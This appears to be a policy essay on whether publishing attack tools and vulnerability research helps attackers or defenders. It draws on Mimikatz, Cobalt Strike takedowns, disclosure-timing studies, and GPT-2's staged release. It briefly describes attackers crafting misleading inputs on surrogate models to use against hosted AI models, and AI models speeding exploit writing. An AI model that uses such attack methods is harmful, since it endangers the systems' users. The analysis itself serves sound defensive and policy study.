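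**Novices.** Beginners learn from public tools and can build a reputation by improving them. Moore recalls that contributing to Metasploit served as a job reference for people in places like Malaysia, where the technology industry was small. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, which outlines the arguments on both sides, adds that restrictions would hurt poorer people most. *Adding to the Dialogue* accepts that restrictions would keep some people out and defends this by comparison with medicine. Doctors need a licence, and patients need a prescription for some medicines but not for others, so testers could be required to qualify for the more dangerous tools. A compromise seems easier here than on the other points, because a student can learn a great deal from a tool that every security product already recognises.

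Neither side had a convincing way to enforce restrictions. Bejtlich himself saw no point in asking researchers to keep their tools private, and he agreed that it is hard to tell offensive from defensive software. Security products, for example, hide from attackers much as malware hides from security products. Miessler took a middle position. He favours more tools wherever people can learn from them and improve, and would discuss controls only where defenders have no realistic chance of doing so. This test makes at least part of the dispute measurable. *Utilitarian Nightmare* (Caudill, 2020) treats releasing a tool as an ethical question for its author to answer.

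### Mimikatz and Microsoft's response

Windows keeps some login credentials in memory so that people don't have to type their password every time they open a shared folder. Mimikatz, a tool that the French programmer Benjamin Delpy first released in 2011, extracts these credentials. An intruder who controls one computer can use it to get the credentials of anyone logged in there. If one of those people is an administrator, their credentials may give the intruder access to hundreds of other computers.

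*Misconceptions* cites Mimikatz in favour of open release. According to the post, Delpy published the source code only after "clandestine services" had stolen it from him at a security conference in Russia. If so, at least one capable attacker already had the code, and publication mostly helped everyone else, including defenders who wanted to study it but also many intruders. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* says Mimikatz became a staple of state-backed intrusions almost immediately after its release.

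According to the outline of arguments, Mimikatz led to two improvements in Windows. One is a protected mode that stops most programs from reading the memory of the process that handles logins. The other, Credential Guard, keeps secrets in an isolated area that an intruder can't read even after taking control of the rest of Windows. Both make credential theft harder in general, whereas a patch would have closed only one route.

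The dates are consistent with the release of Mimikatz having pushed Microsoft to act. Microsoft offered the first protection for logins in 2013 and the second in 2015, and Mimikatz was by then the best-known way to steal Windows credentials. It is harder to say how much publication contributed. Delpy's release may have embarrassed Microsoft into acting, as Moore would predict. Or Microsoft may have acted because intruders were using Mimikatz against its customers, in which case the tool improved Windows through the damage it did. Both probably happened. Intruders still had about two years with the tool before the first protection arrived, and longer against organisations that kept old versions of Windows or never switched on the new features.

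### Cobalt Strike and the vetted sale

Cobalt Strike was an attempt at the restricted release that Thompson's side wanted. TechTarget's *Microsoft, Fortra get court order to disrupt Cobalt Strike* describes it as a commercial command-and-control program for red teams, first sold in 2012 and owned since 2020 by the company now called Fortra. The seller vetted its buyers and, according to *Misconceptions*, refused some foreign ones. Intruders still obtained and used cracked copies, with the licence check disabled, and *Misconceptions* claims that these ran on most of the Cobalt Strike servers visible on the internet.

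Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked cracked copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. Some hospitals had to cancel medical procedures and delay test results and chemotherapy. We can't tell how many of these attacks the vetting failed to prevent and how many would have happened with some other tool.

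On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares threat information among healthcare organisations, to disrupt the servers behind cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. The order let Microsoft take over the internet addresses that criminals used to control infected computers, which cut them off from their victims. *Microsoft Teams Up to Take Legal Action Against Cybercriminals* (Pallardy) expected this to strain the criminals' resources but not stop them.

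Two years later, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in the wild had fallen by 80%. The partners had seized more than 200 domains. According to The Record, the average time from detecting a server to taking it down had dropped to under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. Police also helped through Operation Morpheus, an investigation led by Britain's National Crime Agency in which Fortra took part. TechTarget says the operation dealt with 690 internet addresses associated with criminal activity.

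These results are good if accurate, but the 80% figure comes from Fortra, which has an interest in showing that criminals no longer use its product. The figure also counts copies of only one program. An intruder who gave up Cobalt Strike could switch to Mythic or Havoc, free tools that do similar work. Ransomware victims benefit only if the switch made attacks slower, rarer or easier to detect, which the figure doesn't measure. The seizures were also limited geographically. Fortra's Bob Erdman told Cybersecurity Dive that the domains were generally under US jurisdiction.

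Vetting buyers did not keep Cobalt Strike away from criminals, and opponents of restriction cite this as proof that vetting fails. But vetting also made some copies unauthorised, which gave the owner grounds to go to court over them. The author of a free tool has no such grounds, because every copy is authorised. The court order still came more than ten years after the first sale, so anyone who sells a restricted tool should probably plan for cracked copies from the start.

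### Laws, employers and platforms

Some governments have tried to control attack tools by law. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on computer crime, requires its members to criminalise making or distributing programs designed primarily for committing such crimes. Germany and the United Kingdom passed such laws. *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering* stated that there were no known prosecutions of security researchers under them when it appeared. The treaty makes an exception for authorised testing, and proving that a tool like Metasploit exists primarily for crime would be hard when thousands of professionals use it at work.

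Metasploit's wide use seems to have protected Moore in export law too, as he had bet it would. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among several dozen countries to control exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. When its members considered applying it to exploit tools, Moore says, even the people pushing for controls didn't want to include Metasploit, because everyone depended on it.

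In practice, employers and websites often decide whether an attack tool is released. Salesforce's red team wrote Meatpistol, which cut the time to produce new malware implants from days to seconds. The team planned to publish the code after presenting it at the DEF CON conference. According to a Santa Clara University teaching case, an executive told the team shortly before the talk not to release the code, and then told them to cancel. The team gave the talk anyway.

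In 2021, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where most authors of free tools publish their code, removed a researcher's exploit code. The code targeted flaws in Microsoft's own Exchange mail server that attackers were exploiting at the time. Many researchers objected, and GitHub then revised its policy to explicitly allow exploit code and other dual-use security software. It kept the right to step in when somebody uses the site itself to deliver an attack in progress. Outside that narrow exception, authors still decide whether to make their tools public.

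### Published techniques as training data

Patrick Fussell, who heads the IBM team that imitates attackers, used to think that the value of sharing attack techniques among professionals usually outweighed the harm. In the IBM article he doubts that this will remain true much longer. Six years ago, he argues, a less experienced attacker who read about a new technique had to study it, build a test network and work through the failures before he could use it, which gave defenders time to prepare. Developers now train language models on much of the public web, including blog posts, code and conference talks about attacks, and anyone can ask these models for help. An attacker with patience and a decent model therefore no longer needs years of experience.

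Explaining a technique but withholding the code therefore gives defenders less extra time than it used to. Fussell doesn't measure how much less, but Anand's exploit, produced from a React patch in 30 minutes, suggests that the delay has nearly disappeared for some tasks.

Training does delay a model's knowledge of new techniques. The host of The Hacker's Cache told Moore that ChatGPT had directed him to version 3 of Metasploit when the current version was 6. Moore took some comfort from this lag, since a model can't have learned about a technique that appeared after its training. But a published technique is available to models immediately, even without training, because a user can paste a new article into the prompt and an agent with web access can find the article itself.

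Keeping a technique private helps only if models can't rediscover it. This applies Rescorla's question about rediscovery to techniques. Moore doubted that models would find new flaws in the near term, but bikini has since used one to help find dozens. Hiding a technique achieves little if a model would suggest it to anyone who asked, though it may help a lot if the idea took a researcher a year to develop.

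Fussell expects the most advanced work to move into invitation-only groups. He sees early signs in conference talks that leave out the code and in tools that authors give only to people they know. Techniques would stay effective for longer, and defenders in the groups would learn about them earlier and in more detail. Beginners would find it harder to get started, and security companies that build their detection from public research would need private partners instead. Those companies' customers, including the small offices that Bejtlich worried about, would face fewer criminals with the newest techniques but might have worse protection against the ones who had them.

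The groups would also have to deal with leaks. Fortra could ask a court to act against servers that ran its program without a licence, but if a member of a private group passes on a technique, the others have no similar remedy, because nobody needs a licence to use an idea.

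## What happens after attack code is published?

Most people who argued over disclosure and attack tools relied on cases they remembered, such as a worm that contained published code or a vendor that ignored a private report. A few researchers have counted attacks and patches across many vulnerabilities. They largely agree that attacks start sooner after publication. It is much harder to tell from their counts how much extra damage publication does, and none of the researchers counted the attacks that publication prevented.

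### Do attackers prefer flaws with published code?

The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) covers the 59,695 vulnerabilities added to the CVE catalogue from 2017 to 2020. Kenna Security, which sells software that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, commissioned the report from Cyentia, a research company. Kenna supplied repair records from nearly 500 organisations, and the security company Fortinet shared records of attacks.

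Cyentia counts anything from a bare demonstration to a working attack as exploit code. It counts a vulnerability as exploited if somebody detected an attempt to use it, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The first four rows of this table come from the report, and the last two are calculated from them by division.

| | 1999–2017 | 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 94,077 | 59,695 |
| With published exploit code | 22.4% | 6.5% |
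| Exploited | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Both | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Exploited, among those with published code | 5.4% | 20% |
| Exploited, among those without | 0.8% | 2.6% |

In the later period, attackers exploited 20% of the vulnerabilities with published code (1.3/6.5) and 2.6% of those without it (2.4/93.5), a ratio of about eight. The ratio for the earlier period is about seven. The rise from 5.4% to 20% for vulnerabilities with published code probably doesn't reflect a change in attackers' habits, because Cyentia had added new sources of attack data and the catalogue had grown quickly after 2017.

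An administrator can use these figures to decide what to patch first, but a researcher deciding whether to publish needs to know how much her code would change the chance of an attack, which the figures don't measure. Attackers and researchers both prefer flaws that are easy to exploit in widely used software, so they may often choose the same ones independently.

This alone could produce the whole difference. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 flaws are attractive, and attackers exploit 28% of the attractive ones and 1% of the others, whether or not anyone publishes code. Suppose also that researchers publish code for 45 of the attractive flaws and 18 of the other 900. Attackers will then exploit about 20% of the flaws with published code and 2.6% of the rest, as in the real data, even though publication had no effect.

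Nobody believes the effect is really zero, since some of the worms Culp complained about in 2001 contained published code unchanged. But publication can't explain every attack, because about two-thirds of the exploited vulnerabilities in the later period had no published code. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* examined 473 exploited vulnerabilities from 2019 and found that attacks began before the code was public in 21% of the cases where it could compare the dates.

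In the later report, exploited vulnerabilities with published code also had almost 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. Among flaws that let an attacker run his own code on a remote computer, Cyentia found that the ratio was nearly 30. This is better evidence of an effect than the comparison of 20% with 2.6%, because flaws of one kind differ less in how attractive they are to attackers. They can still differ in how many people use the affected software.

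There are two more reasons to doubt that publication multiplied attacks by anything like 15. Security products recognise known code more easily than unknown code, so attacks with private exploits are more likely to go uncounted. Cyentia also acknowledged in the earlier report that some of the detections came from red teams testing defences, and a red team is more likely to use an exploit that it can download.

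All these figures also predate AI models that can write exploits. If attackers can now build exploits from patches as quickly as Anand did, a flaw without published code should no longer be much safer than one with it.

### When the code comes before the patch

Cyentia also compared vulnerabilities whose exploit code appeared before the patch with those whose code appeared after it. Attacks on the first group came 98 days earlier on average, measured from the patch's release. The earlier report found a difference of 47 days. Cyentia explains that the gap between the groups grows over time, so a study that follows them for longer will find a larger average. Neither number therefore measures how long a researcher would delay attacks by waiting for a patch.

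Cyentia had three hypotheses about the cause of the shift:

1. Early code leads organisations to repair their systems earlier, which helps defenders.
2. Early code lets security companies write detection signatures earlier, so attacks only seem to start sooner because defenders notice them sooner.
3. Early code lets attackers start sooner.

Cyentia compared repair times and rejected the first hypothesis. Organisations took a mean of 63 days to repair a vulnerability when the code came before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first. These means are approximate because many systems were still unrepaired when the data ended, but the time needed to repair half of the systems shows the same pattern, at 112 days when the code came first and 97 days when the patch came first.

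Early code shows no sign of speeding up repairs, but the ten-day delay may have nothing to do with the code. Cyentia counted repair time from the day the vulnerability entered the catalogue, so the count can include days before a patch existed. The mix of products could also affect the result. Organisations repaired half of their Google and Microsoft vulnerabilities in about 22 days, but needed about 900 days for Linux and SAP, so a few more slow products in one group could easily produce a ten-day gap.

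To test the second hypothesis, Cyentia added the dates when signatures became available. If attacks had been going on unnoticed, detections should jump once a signature is in place. Signatures detected attacks on 17% of the vulnerabilities on their first day, but those detections made up less than 0.2% of all attack activity in the study. A few attacks were probably under way before anyone could detect them, but most came later. Signatures also tended to appear sooner when the patch came first, perhaps because vendors and security companies had coordinated. Cyentia rejected this hypothesis too, with stronger evidence than it had for rejecting the first.

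That left the third hypothesis, which Cyentia said it could not reject. As support, it cited figures showing that flaws with published code were exploited more widely and heavily. Those figures compare flaws with and without published code, so they don't directly show what happens when the same code comes out earlier.

Cyentia tested only two other explanations for the 98 days, although the report's summary claims that it ruled out every other one. A third is that some vendors are slow to release patches. Suppose that two flaws become public on the same day, that exploit code for both appears 20 days later, and that attacks on both begin 60 days after the flaws become public. One vendor releases its patch on the first day and the other takes 50 days. The code then appears after the fast vendor's patch but before the slow vendor's. Attacks begin 60 days after the fast vendor's patch and only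 ten days after the slow vendor's. Measured from the patch, attacks on the slow vendor's flaw come 50 days earlier, although the attackers behave identically.

The Cyentia Institute was more careful in its earlier report. It said that it still had to account for confounding factors, and that the burst of exploit code around the day of a patch probably reflected many people realising at the same time that a flaw was important. The later report does not address that possibility.

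Kenna's role is a smaller concern. The company sells defenders advice on which vulnerabilities to fix, so the finding that few are ever exploited suits its business, but it had no obvious stake in whether researchers publish attack code before or after a patch.

Cyentia recommends that researchers wait until some time after the patch is out before they release exploit code. It praises Project Zero for adding 30 days so that users can install the patch before the full details are published. One reason is that organisations patch slowly. In the earlier report, they needed about a month after a patch to fix half of the affected systems and about five months to fix 80%. Exploit code released on the same day as the patch therefore reaches attackers while nearly every system is still vulnerable.

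### The same number of attacks, but sooner

Cyentia compared published code with no code, and early code with late code. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) made a comparison closer to the one Culp and Schneier argued about. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares how attacks spread after full disclosure and after limited disclosure, their term for coordinated disclosure. Their data were 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their article for the LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog.

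After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. But they also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same under both kinds of disclosure.

This makes it seem even less likely that publication caused Cyentia's factor of 15. Limited disclosure delays the public details, but they usually come out eventually, so the similar totals are unsurprising. If a researcher is going to publish anyway, delaying the details mostly changes when the attacks happen.

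The timing can still matter a good deal. According to Cyentia's repair figures, half of the affected systems are vulnerable one month after a patch, and a fifth after five months. All else being equal, 1,000 attempted attacks would succeed about 500 times at one month and 200 times at five months.

Mitra and Ransbotham don't conclude that limited disclosure is better. They write in the LSE article that attackers give up on a flaw when attacks on it stop working, so the earlier end of attacks under full disclosure suggests that firms also protected themselves earlier. This is plausible, but attack alerts are only indirect evidence of countermeasures. Attackers who started early may also have run out of easy victims early, or moved on to a newer flaw. Cyentia, which had repair records, found that repairs were no faster when exploit code came out before the patch. This finding gives Mitra and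 Ransbotham's more hopeful explanation little support, although the two results don't strictly conflict, because Cyentia's data cover a later period and exploit code in particular.

Full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many vulnerabilities at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers deliberately take advantage of busy periods, when security staff must divide their attention. If that is still true, the large number of AI-assisted reports in 2026 makes full disclosure more dangerous than it was in the period they studied.

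Announcing a flaw can set off attacks even when a patch comes with the announcement. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Nandkumar, Arora and Telang, 2006) compared attacks on secret flaws, public but unpatched flaws, and patched flaws. Patched flaws drew the most attacks on average. When a patch was the first public news of a flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. When the flaw was already public, the patch reduced attacks, but they slowly rose again.

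Those findings support Rescorla's assumption that a vendor's announcement does some harm. However, attacks on secret flaws increased slowly until publication and then fell rapidly, which is harder to reconcile with the usual account of full disclosure. Perhaps users protected themselves once they knew, or attackers who had relied on secrecy lost interest. Either would be a benefit of publication that would not show up in a count of attacks after the announcement.

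### Does disclosure make vendors patch faster?

Schneier's main argument for full disclosure was that it forces vendors to act. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested this with data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that ran a vulnerability database. It estimated that disclosure makes a vendor that hasn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of finishing a patch on any given day would take 100 days on average. Disclosure would raise that chance to about 2.5% and shorten the average to about 40 days.

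They also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster, that open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones, and that vendors responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC disclosed the flaw. The last result suggests that vendors' speed depends on who discloses a flaw as well as on whether it is public. A second data set gave consistent results.

The study by Arora and colleagues is the best evidence here that defenders gain something from disclosure, and Cyentia's repair times don't contradict it. Arora and colleagues measured how fast vendors released patches, whereas Cyentia's first test measured how fast organisations installed them. Cyentia presents that test as evidence against the claim that early exploit code brings quicker patches, but disclosure may push a vendor to release a patch sooner without making its customers install it any faster. Arora and colleagues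 also studied the disclosure of vulnerabilities in general, which doesn't require publishing exploit code.

*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the personal blog The Shape of Code, reanalyzes the data that Arora and colleagues released and gives more reason for caution. In the raw data, vendors took longer to patch the flaws that were public. The blogger suggests that finders tend to report severe flaws privately and that vendors fix severe flaws first, which would hide any benefit of disclosure. He then fits a model that accounts for severity and interprets it as showing that privately reported flaws take about 35% longer to patch.

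The blogger seems to have read the result backwards. In a model of this kind, a positive coefficient means that patches arrive sooner. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source software are positive, which matches what Arora and colleagues found. His average also implies faster patches for private reports. For a flaw of typical severity, his coefficients imply faster patches after private reporting in 2001 and 2002, and after public disclosure only in 2003. The model also explains little of the variation, as he acknowledges. This does not refute the original study, which used a different model, but it shows that the answer depends heavily on how the analyst adjusts for differences between public and private cases.

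If we take the factor of two and a half at face value, it supports deadlines more than instant publication. Suppose pressure cut the 300 days Larder's engineers take to 120, rather than to the 30 in the earlier example. The expected harm would then be 600 units with instant publication, about 5 with a 120-day deadline, and still about 29 with no deadline. Pressure is useful, but users do much better if the vendor faces it while the flaw is still secret.

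### Which public tools do intruders use?

Studies of single vulnerabilities can't settle the dispute over tools that stay useful after any one flaw is fixed. Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, noticed that neither side had much evidence. He mapped which groups of attackers use which free tools, hoping to make the discussion more productive (Litvak 2020, *VB2020*).

Litvak needed a way to recognise a tool's code inside other programs. *The OST map* describes how he compiled leading open-source projects, including Mimikatz, with many different settings to produce the patterns that each could leave in a finished program. He then searched for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples. According to The Daily Swig (2020), he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from security companies' existing reports. Information Security Buzz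 (2020) gives the total as 129 projects.

The projects attackers used most often were remote access tools, which let an intruder control a computer from elsewhere, and code for running a program inside another program's memory. Empire, the tool whose new version started the argument in December 2019, was among the leading remote access tools. Litvak told The Daily Swig that he questioned how beneficial such tools are, since they give an intruder everything he needs in one package. He also said hard data on the benefits of public tools was missing.

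Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about attackers, scanned the internet for the servers that command-and-control software uses to send orders. Its *Adversary Infrastructure Report 2020* (2021) lists more than 10,000 of them. Over 40% ran open-source tools, and 13.5% ran Cobalt Strike with its recognisable default settings.

The count includes an unknown number of honest users. Recorded Future says that many of the Cobalt Strike and Metasploit servers at large American hosting companies probably belong to authorised red teams. But it also cites research by PwC and BlackBerry, which found that most of the Cobalt Strike deployments they could examine used cracked or trial copies. The count also omits servers whose owners had hidden the usual signs, which careful attackers are the most likely to do.

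More recent records show that intruders still use public tools. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020, last updated May 2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, includes the example of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems in which the intruder used publicly available tools.

Even a perfect count of use would not measure uplift, because intruders who use public tools may also have their own. The Daily Swig gives the example of Turla, a state-backed group that had used Metasploit for two years to get into a target. According to Litvak, this helps Turla stay anonymous, but the map doesn't show that Metasploit let Turla break into anything it couldn't already break into.

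Litvak's least skilled group is probably different. Its members copy public code with little understanding of it and often forget to remove text that gives them away. People who can't clean up copied code are unlikely to have written their own, so their uplift may be large. The criminals in between understand the tools and adapt them. Litvak thinks they use public code to save money, in which case the uplift is whatever they can do with the savings. To estimate uplift, somebody would have to find out what the same intruders could do without the tool, or at least compare attacks before and after its release.

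The map did give defenders one benefit, a way to detect malware that borrows code from public tools. Code is harder to disguise than the text inside a program, so patterns in the tools' code make good signatures. Intezer told The Daily Swig that it had searched for code from one of the memory tools and found many almost undetected samples from Lazarus, a group widely linked to North Korea. The method doesn't work against attackers who write their own code.

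### Attacks that never happened

These studies are much better at finding the costs of publication than its benefits, because every data set described above begins with something that a sensor or an analyst could observe, such as an attack, a patch or a server. Prevented attacks leave no such trace. If a red team breaks into an office's payroll server and the server is then repaired, nobody will ever know whether an intruder would have used the same route.

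A randomised trial could measure the benefit in principle. Suppose 4% of small companies suffer a serious breach each year, and a penetration test would cut this to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 5,300 tested companies and as many untested ones. They would also need the companies to report their breaches honestly.

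That trial would show whether testing works, but even Thompson's side of the tool debate accepts that it does. A trial of public release would have to compare testers who can use any public tool with testers limited to restricted ones. To detect a difference between breach rates of 3.0% and 3.2%, the researchers would need about 118,000 companies in each group.

Even a trial of that size would not measure some benefits of public tools. If Mimikatz did push Microsoft to protect the credentials in Windows, the change also protected offices that have never hired a tester. Both groups in the trial would use the same improved Windows, so the difference between their results would not include any of that improvement.

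## When does publication help attackers more than defenders?

Nobody can count prevented attacks, so to judge whether publishing her work will do more harm than good, an author has to estimate what attackers and defenders already know and what each could do with the information she publishes.

### When secrecy works

Hidden defences work best against a first attack. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2001) gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may fall into it once, but he is unlikely to fall for the same trick again, and if he warns his friends it won't work on them either. Swire used this example to explain why soldiers value secrecy and programmers distrust it. Hackers can attack a firewall or a popular program repeatedly with little effort, and they share what they learn, so its defences rarely stay hidden for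 long. A hidden camera can stay secret longer because intruders can pass it many times without learning where it is.

Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises Swire's finished article from 2004, which sorts disclosures by how much they help each side:

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
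| **Much help to attackers** | Military | Information sharing |

The programmers' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" fits the open-source case. It rests on the assumptions that disclosure barely helps attackers, improves the design of defences, and spreads good defences to other people. Swire thinks one or more of these assumptions often fails in practice.

Swire's model only ranks the effects as high or low. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) praised the model but doubted that defenders could estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. Defenders who guess too low will assume that an attack takes weeks to work out when it doesn't. Swire agreed in the comments that the estimate is often hard.

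Dave Aitel (2004), who ran a security company, objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as he needs, so software never faces a true first attack. Swire replied that this argument fails when the program runs on somebody else's computer. The same distinction applies to AI models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can test attacks on it without limit, whereas a developer that hosts its model can watch for repeated attempts and block the user. Hosting gives only partial protection, because an attacker can practise elsewhere. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) studies attackers who develop misleading inputs on a surrogate model and then use them on the real target.

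### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, turned this kind of reasoning into a checklist for scientific research, with AI in mind. They consider only deliberate misuse and protection against it, not the other benefits of open science, so research that fails the checklist may still be worth publishing.

The first factor is counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would get the method even without publication, either by discovering it themselves or by hearing about it from other attackers. The second is whether attackers can absorb and apply what is published. They have to notice and understand the work, and they may need money or skills that it doesn't supply. Work meant for defenders can help attackers too, since a description of a detection system may show how to avoid detection.

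Both factors also apply to defenders, who may already know what the author wants to tell them. A warning is redundant if a technology has only one obvious misuse, but learning about one of many hidden weaknesses may be valuable.

Whether defenders can act on the knowledge depends on three more factors:

- **Effort.** How many more people will work on a solution because of the publication?
- **Existence of a solution.** A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the system works. Some attacks overwhelm any defence. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of nuclear research in the 1960s, since the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.
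- **Cost of spreading it.** The owner of a website can fix it once for all its users, but somebody has to visit every building to change its locks.

A made-up example shows how the factors combine. Suppose there are 1,000 potential attackers. Each has a 20% chance of lacking the method before publication and a 10% chance of being able to use it, and each one who gains it does 1 unit of harm:

$$\text{harm added} = 1{,}000 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 20$$

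Suppose also that attackers who already have the method are doing 100 units of harm, that there is a 50% chance defenders didn't know about it, and that defenders who learn of it repair 60% of the vulnerable systems:

$$\text{harm avoided} = 100 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 30$$

Publication then prevents 10 more units of harm than it causes. If defenders can repair only 10% of the systems, the harm prevented falls to 5 units, and publication causes 15 more units than it prevents. Publication breaks even when defenders can repair 40% of the systems.

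In these formulas, all the new attacks happen before any repairs. If all the repairs came first, they would also stop some of the new attacks, and the break-even rate would fall to about 33%. Warning defenders early moves the outcome towards the second case.

### The Goldilocks zone

Multiplying 0.2 by 0.1 assumes that attackers who lack the method are as skilled as the others. They are probably less skilled, because experts, who can use almost any method, have probably found this one already. Novices are more likely to lack it, but they can't use it.

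With the same averages, 200 of the 1,000 attackers lack the method and 100 are able to use it. If all 100 capable attackers already have it, publication adds no harm. If none of them do, it adds 100 units instead of 20. An author who knows both averages precisely could still be badly wrong about the harm, because it depends on how many attackers are in both groups.

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "Goldilocks zone" for people who are skilled enough to apply published knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it. The zone's width depends on what the author releases. Ready-made exploit code extends it to people with very little skill, and an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had extends it to experts who would not have found it alone. Different parts of one AI publication can therefore help different people. The central idea helps strong researchers who had missed it,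 the code helps weaker programmers, and the trained parameters help those who can't afford to train a model.

AI assistants now widen the zone at one edge by helping less skilled people apply a bare idea, and narrow it at the other by helping more people find the idea for themselves. The net effect probably varies by method.

### Master keys

In many offices and apartment buildings, each lock opens with its own key and with a master key that opens all the others. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003), Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Labs, showed that anyone with the key to one such lock could make the master key. This took little skill and only cheap materials, and it left no evidence. Building managers could limit the damage by splitting a large system into smaller ones, but Blaze knew of no simple and complete remedy short of replacing the locks.

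Novices could use this method, and very few buildings were likely to change their locks soon. In the example above, those two conditions would make publication harmful. Blaze privately circulated the details to locksmiths, police and security experts for some months. He then published anyway, because he had evidence that criminals were already sharing the method. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, he thought counterfactual possession was high.

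After Matt Blaze published a way to make a master key from an ordinary key to the same building, angry locksmiths wrote to him that everybody already knew the method and that it was far too dangerous to publish. *Keep it secret, stupid!* (Blaze, 2003) replied that these complaints cancel each other out. I don't think they do, because locksmiths and professional burglars could all have known the method while most of the tenants and employees who had the keys did not. People who say "everybody knows" tend to mean everybody in their trade, which leaves out many of those who could use a published method but wouldn't have found it themselves.

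Blaze's better argument was that lock designs that resist the attack already existed but sold poorly because buyers didn't know they needed them. Schneier (2003), in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, made the same point and added that some customers would have given up master keys altogether if they had known the risk. He also mentioned a thief who made his own master key to a set of safe-deposit boxes in 1994 and stole $1.5 million in jewels. However, Len Sassaman (2003) reported that people in physical security generally thought users were poor judges of the threats they faced.

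Shevlane and Dafoe use the lock case to show that some flaws are expensive to fix, whereas Schneier uses it to show that secrecy keeps bad products on sale. Shevlane and Dafoe are right about the first year after publication, when nearly every old lock is still in place and many more people know how to defeat it. Schneier is right over several decades, because buildings replace their locks anyway and informed buyers can choose better ones. Whether publication does more good than harm may therefore depend on the period considered.

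### GPT-2 and borrowed rules

*Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, February 2019) announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, abuse or spam, so it withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It released a much smaller version "as an experiment in responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions over time, and shared the biggest ones privately with partners. It released the full model in November.

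Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that security norms supported both releasing and withholding GPT-2. He didn't want AI researchers to abandon the custom of warning people before publishing. But he thought the only practical defence against machine-written disinformation was to use the same tools to identify and answer it. He estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost about $100,000, which a foreign government could easily pay but a small group of defenders could not. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

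Others were more confident. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Richard Socher of Salesforce cited security research when his team published a similar model in full, arguing that researchers need access to such tools to guard against misuse. Aaron Gokaslan, a Brown University student who helped copy GPT-2, pointed out that delays in software disclosure often last only about a month. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that researchers could study the threat and build detectors. The team justified the release with three arguments familiar from the 1990s: attackers could easily build their own, defenders learn from studying attacks, and obscurity doesn't work. Yet Zellers, one of Grover's makers, also suggested in *Why We Released Grover* (2019) that reviewers might vote on whether to release potentially dangerous models.

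The analogy was weak for both sides because OpenAI's partners had no patch to write. They could study how people might misuse GPT-2, but nobody could fix the public's tendency to believe a fluent article. A one-month delay would have been no better matched to the time a repair would take than a nine-month delay.

The nearest thing to a patch was software that could recognise GPT-2's writing. In August OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, whereas existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. If 1% of the articles on a website are machine-written, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both human and machine articles, only about 16% of the articles it flags will be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the share is about 91%. When OpenAI released the full model in November, its own detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, which the company considered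 too low for the detector to be used alone.

The staged release of GPT-2 provided some information about uplift. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of text from the three largest versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. A company that publishes its largest model first can't make this comparison until it is too late to act on it. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse by November, but it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. We therefore can't tell whether the delay prevented harm or there was little harm to prevent.

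### Does openness protect less in AI?

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that misuse of AI often exploits social habits that people can't easily give up. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The "vulnerability" was employees' habit of recognising their boss by his voice, which is useful nearly all the time.

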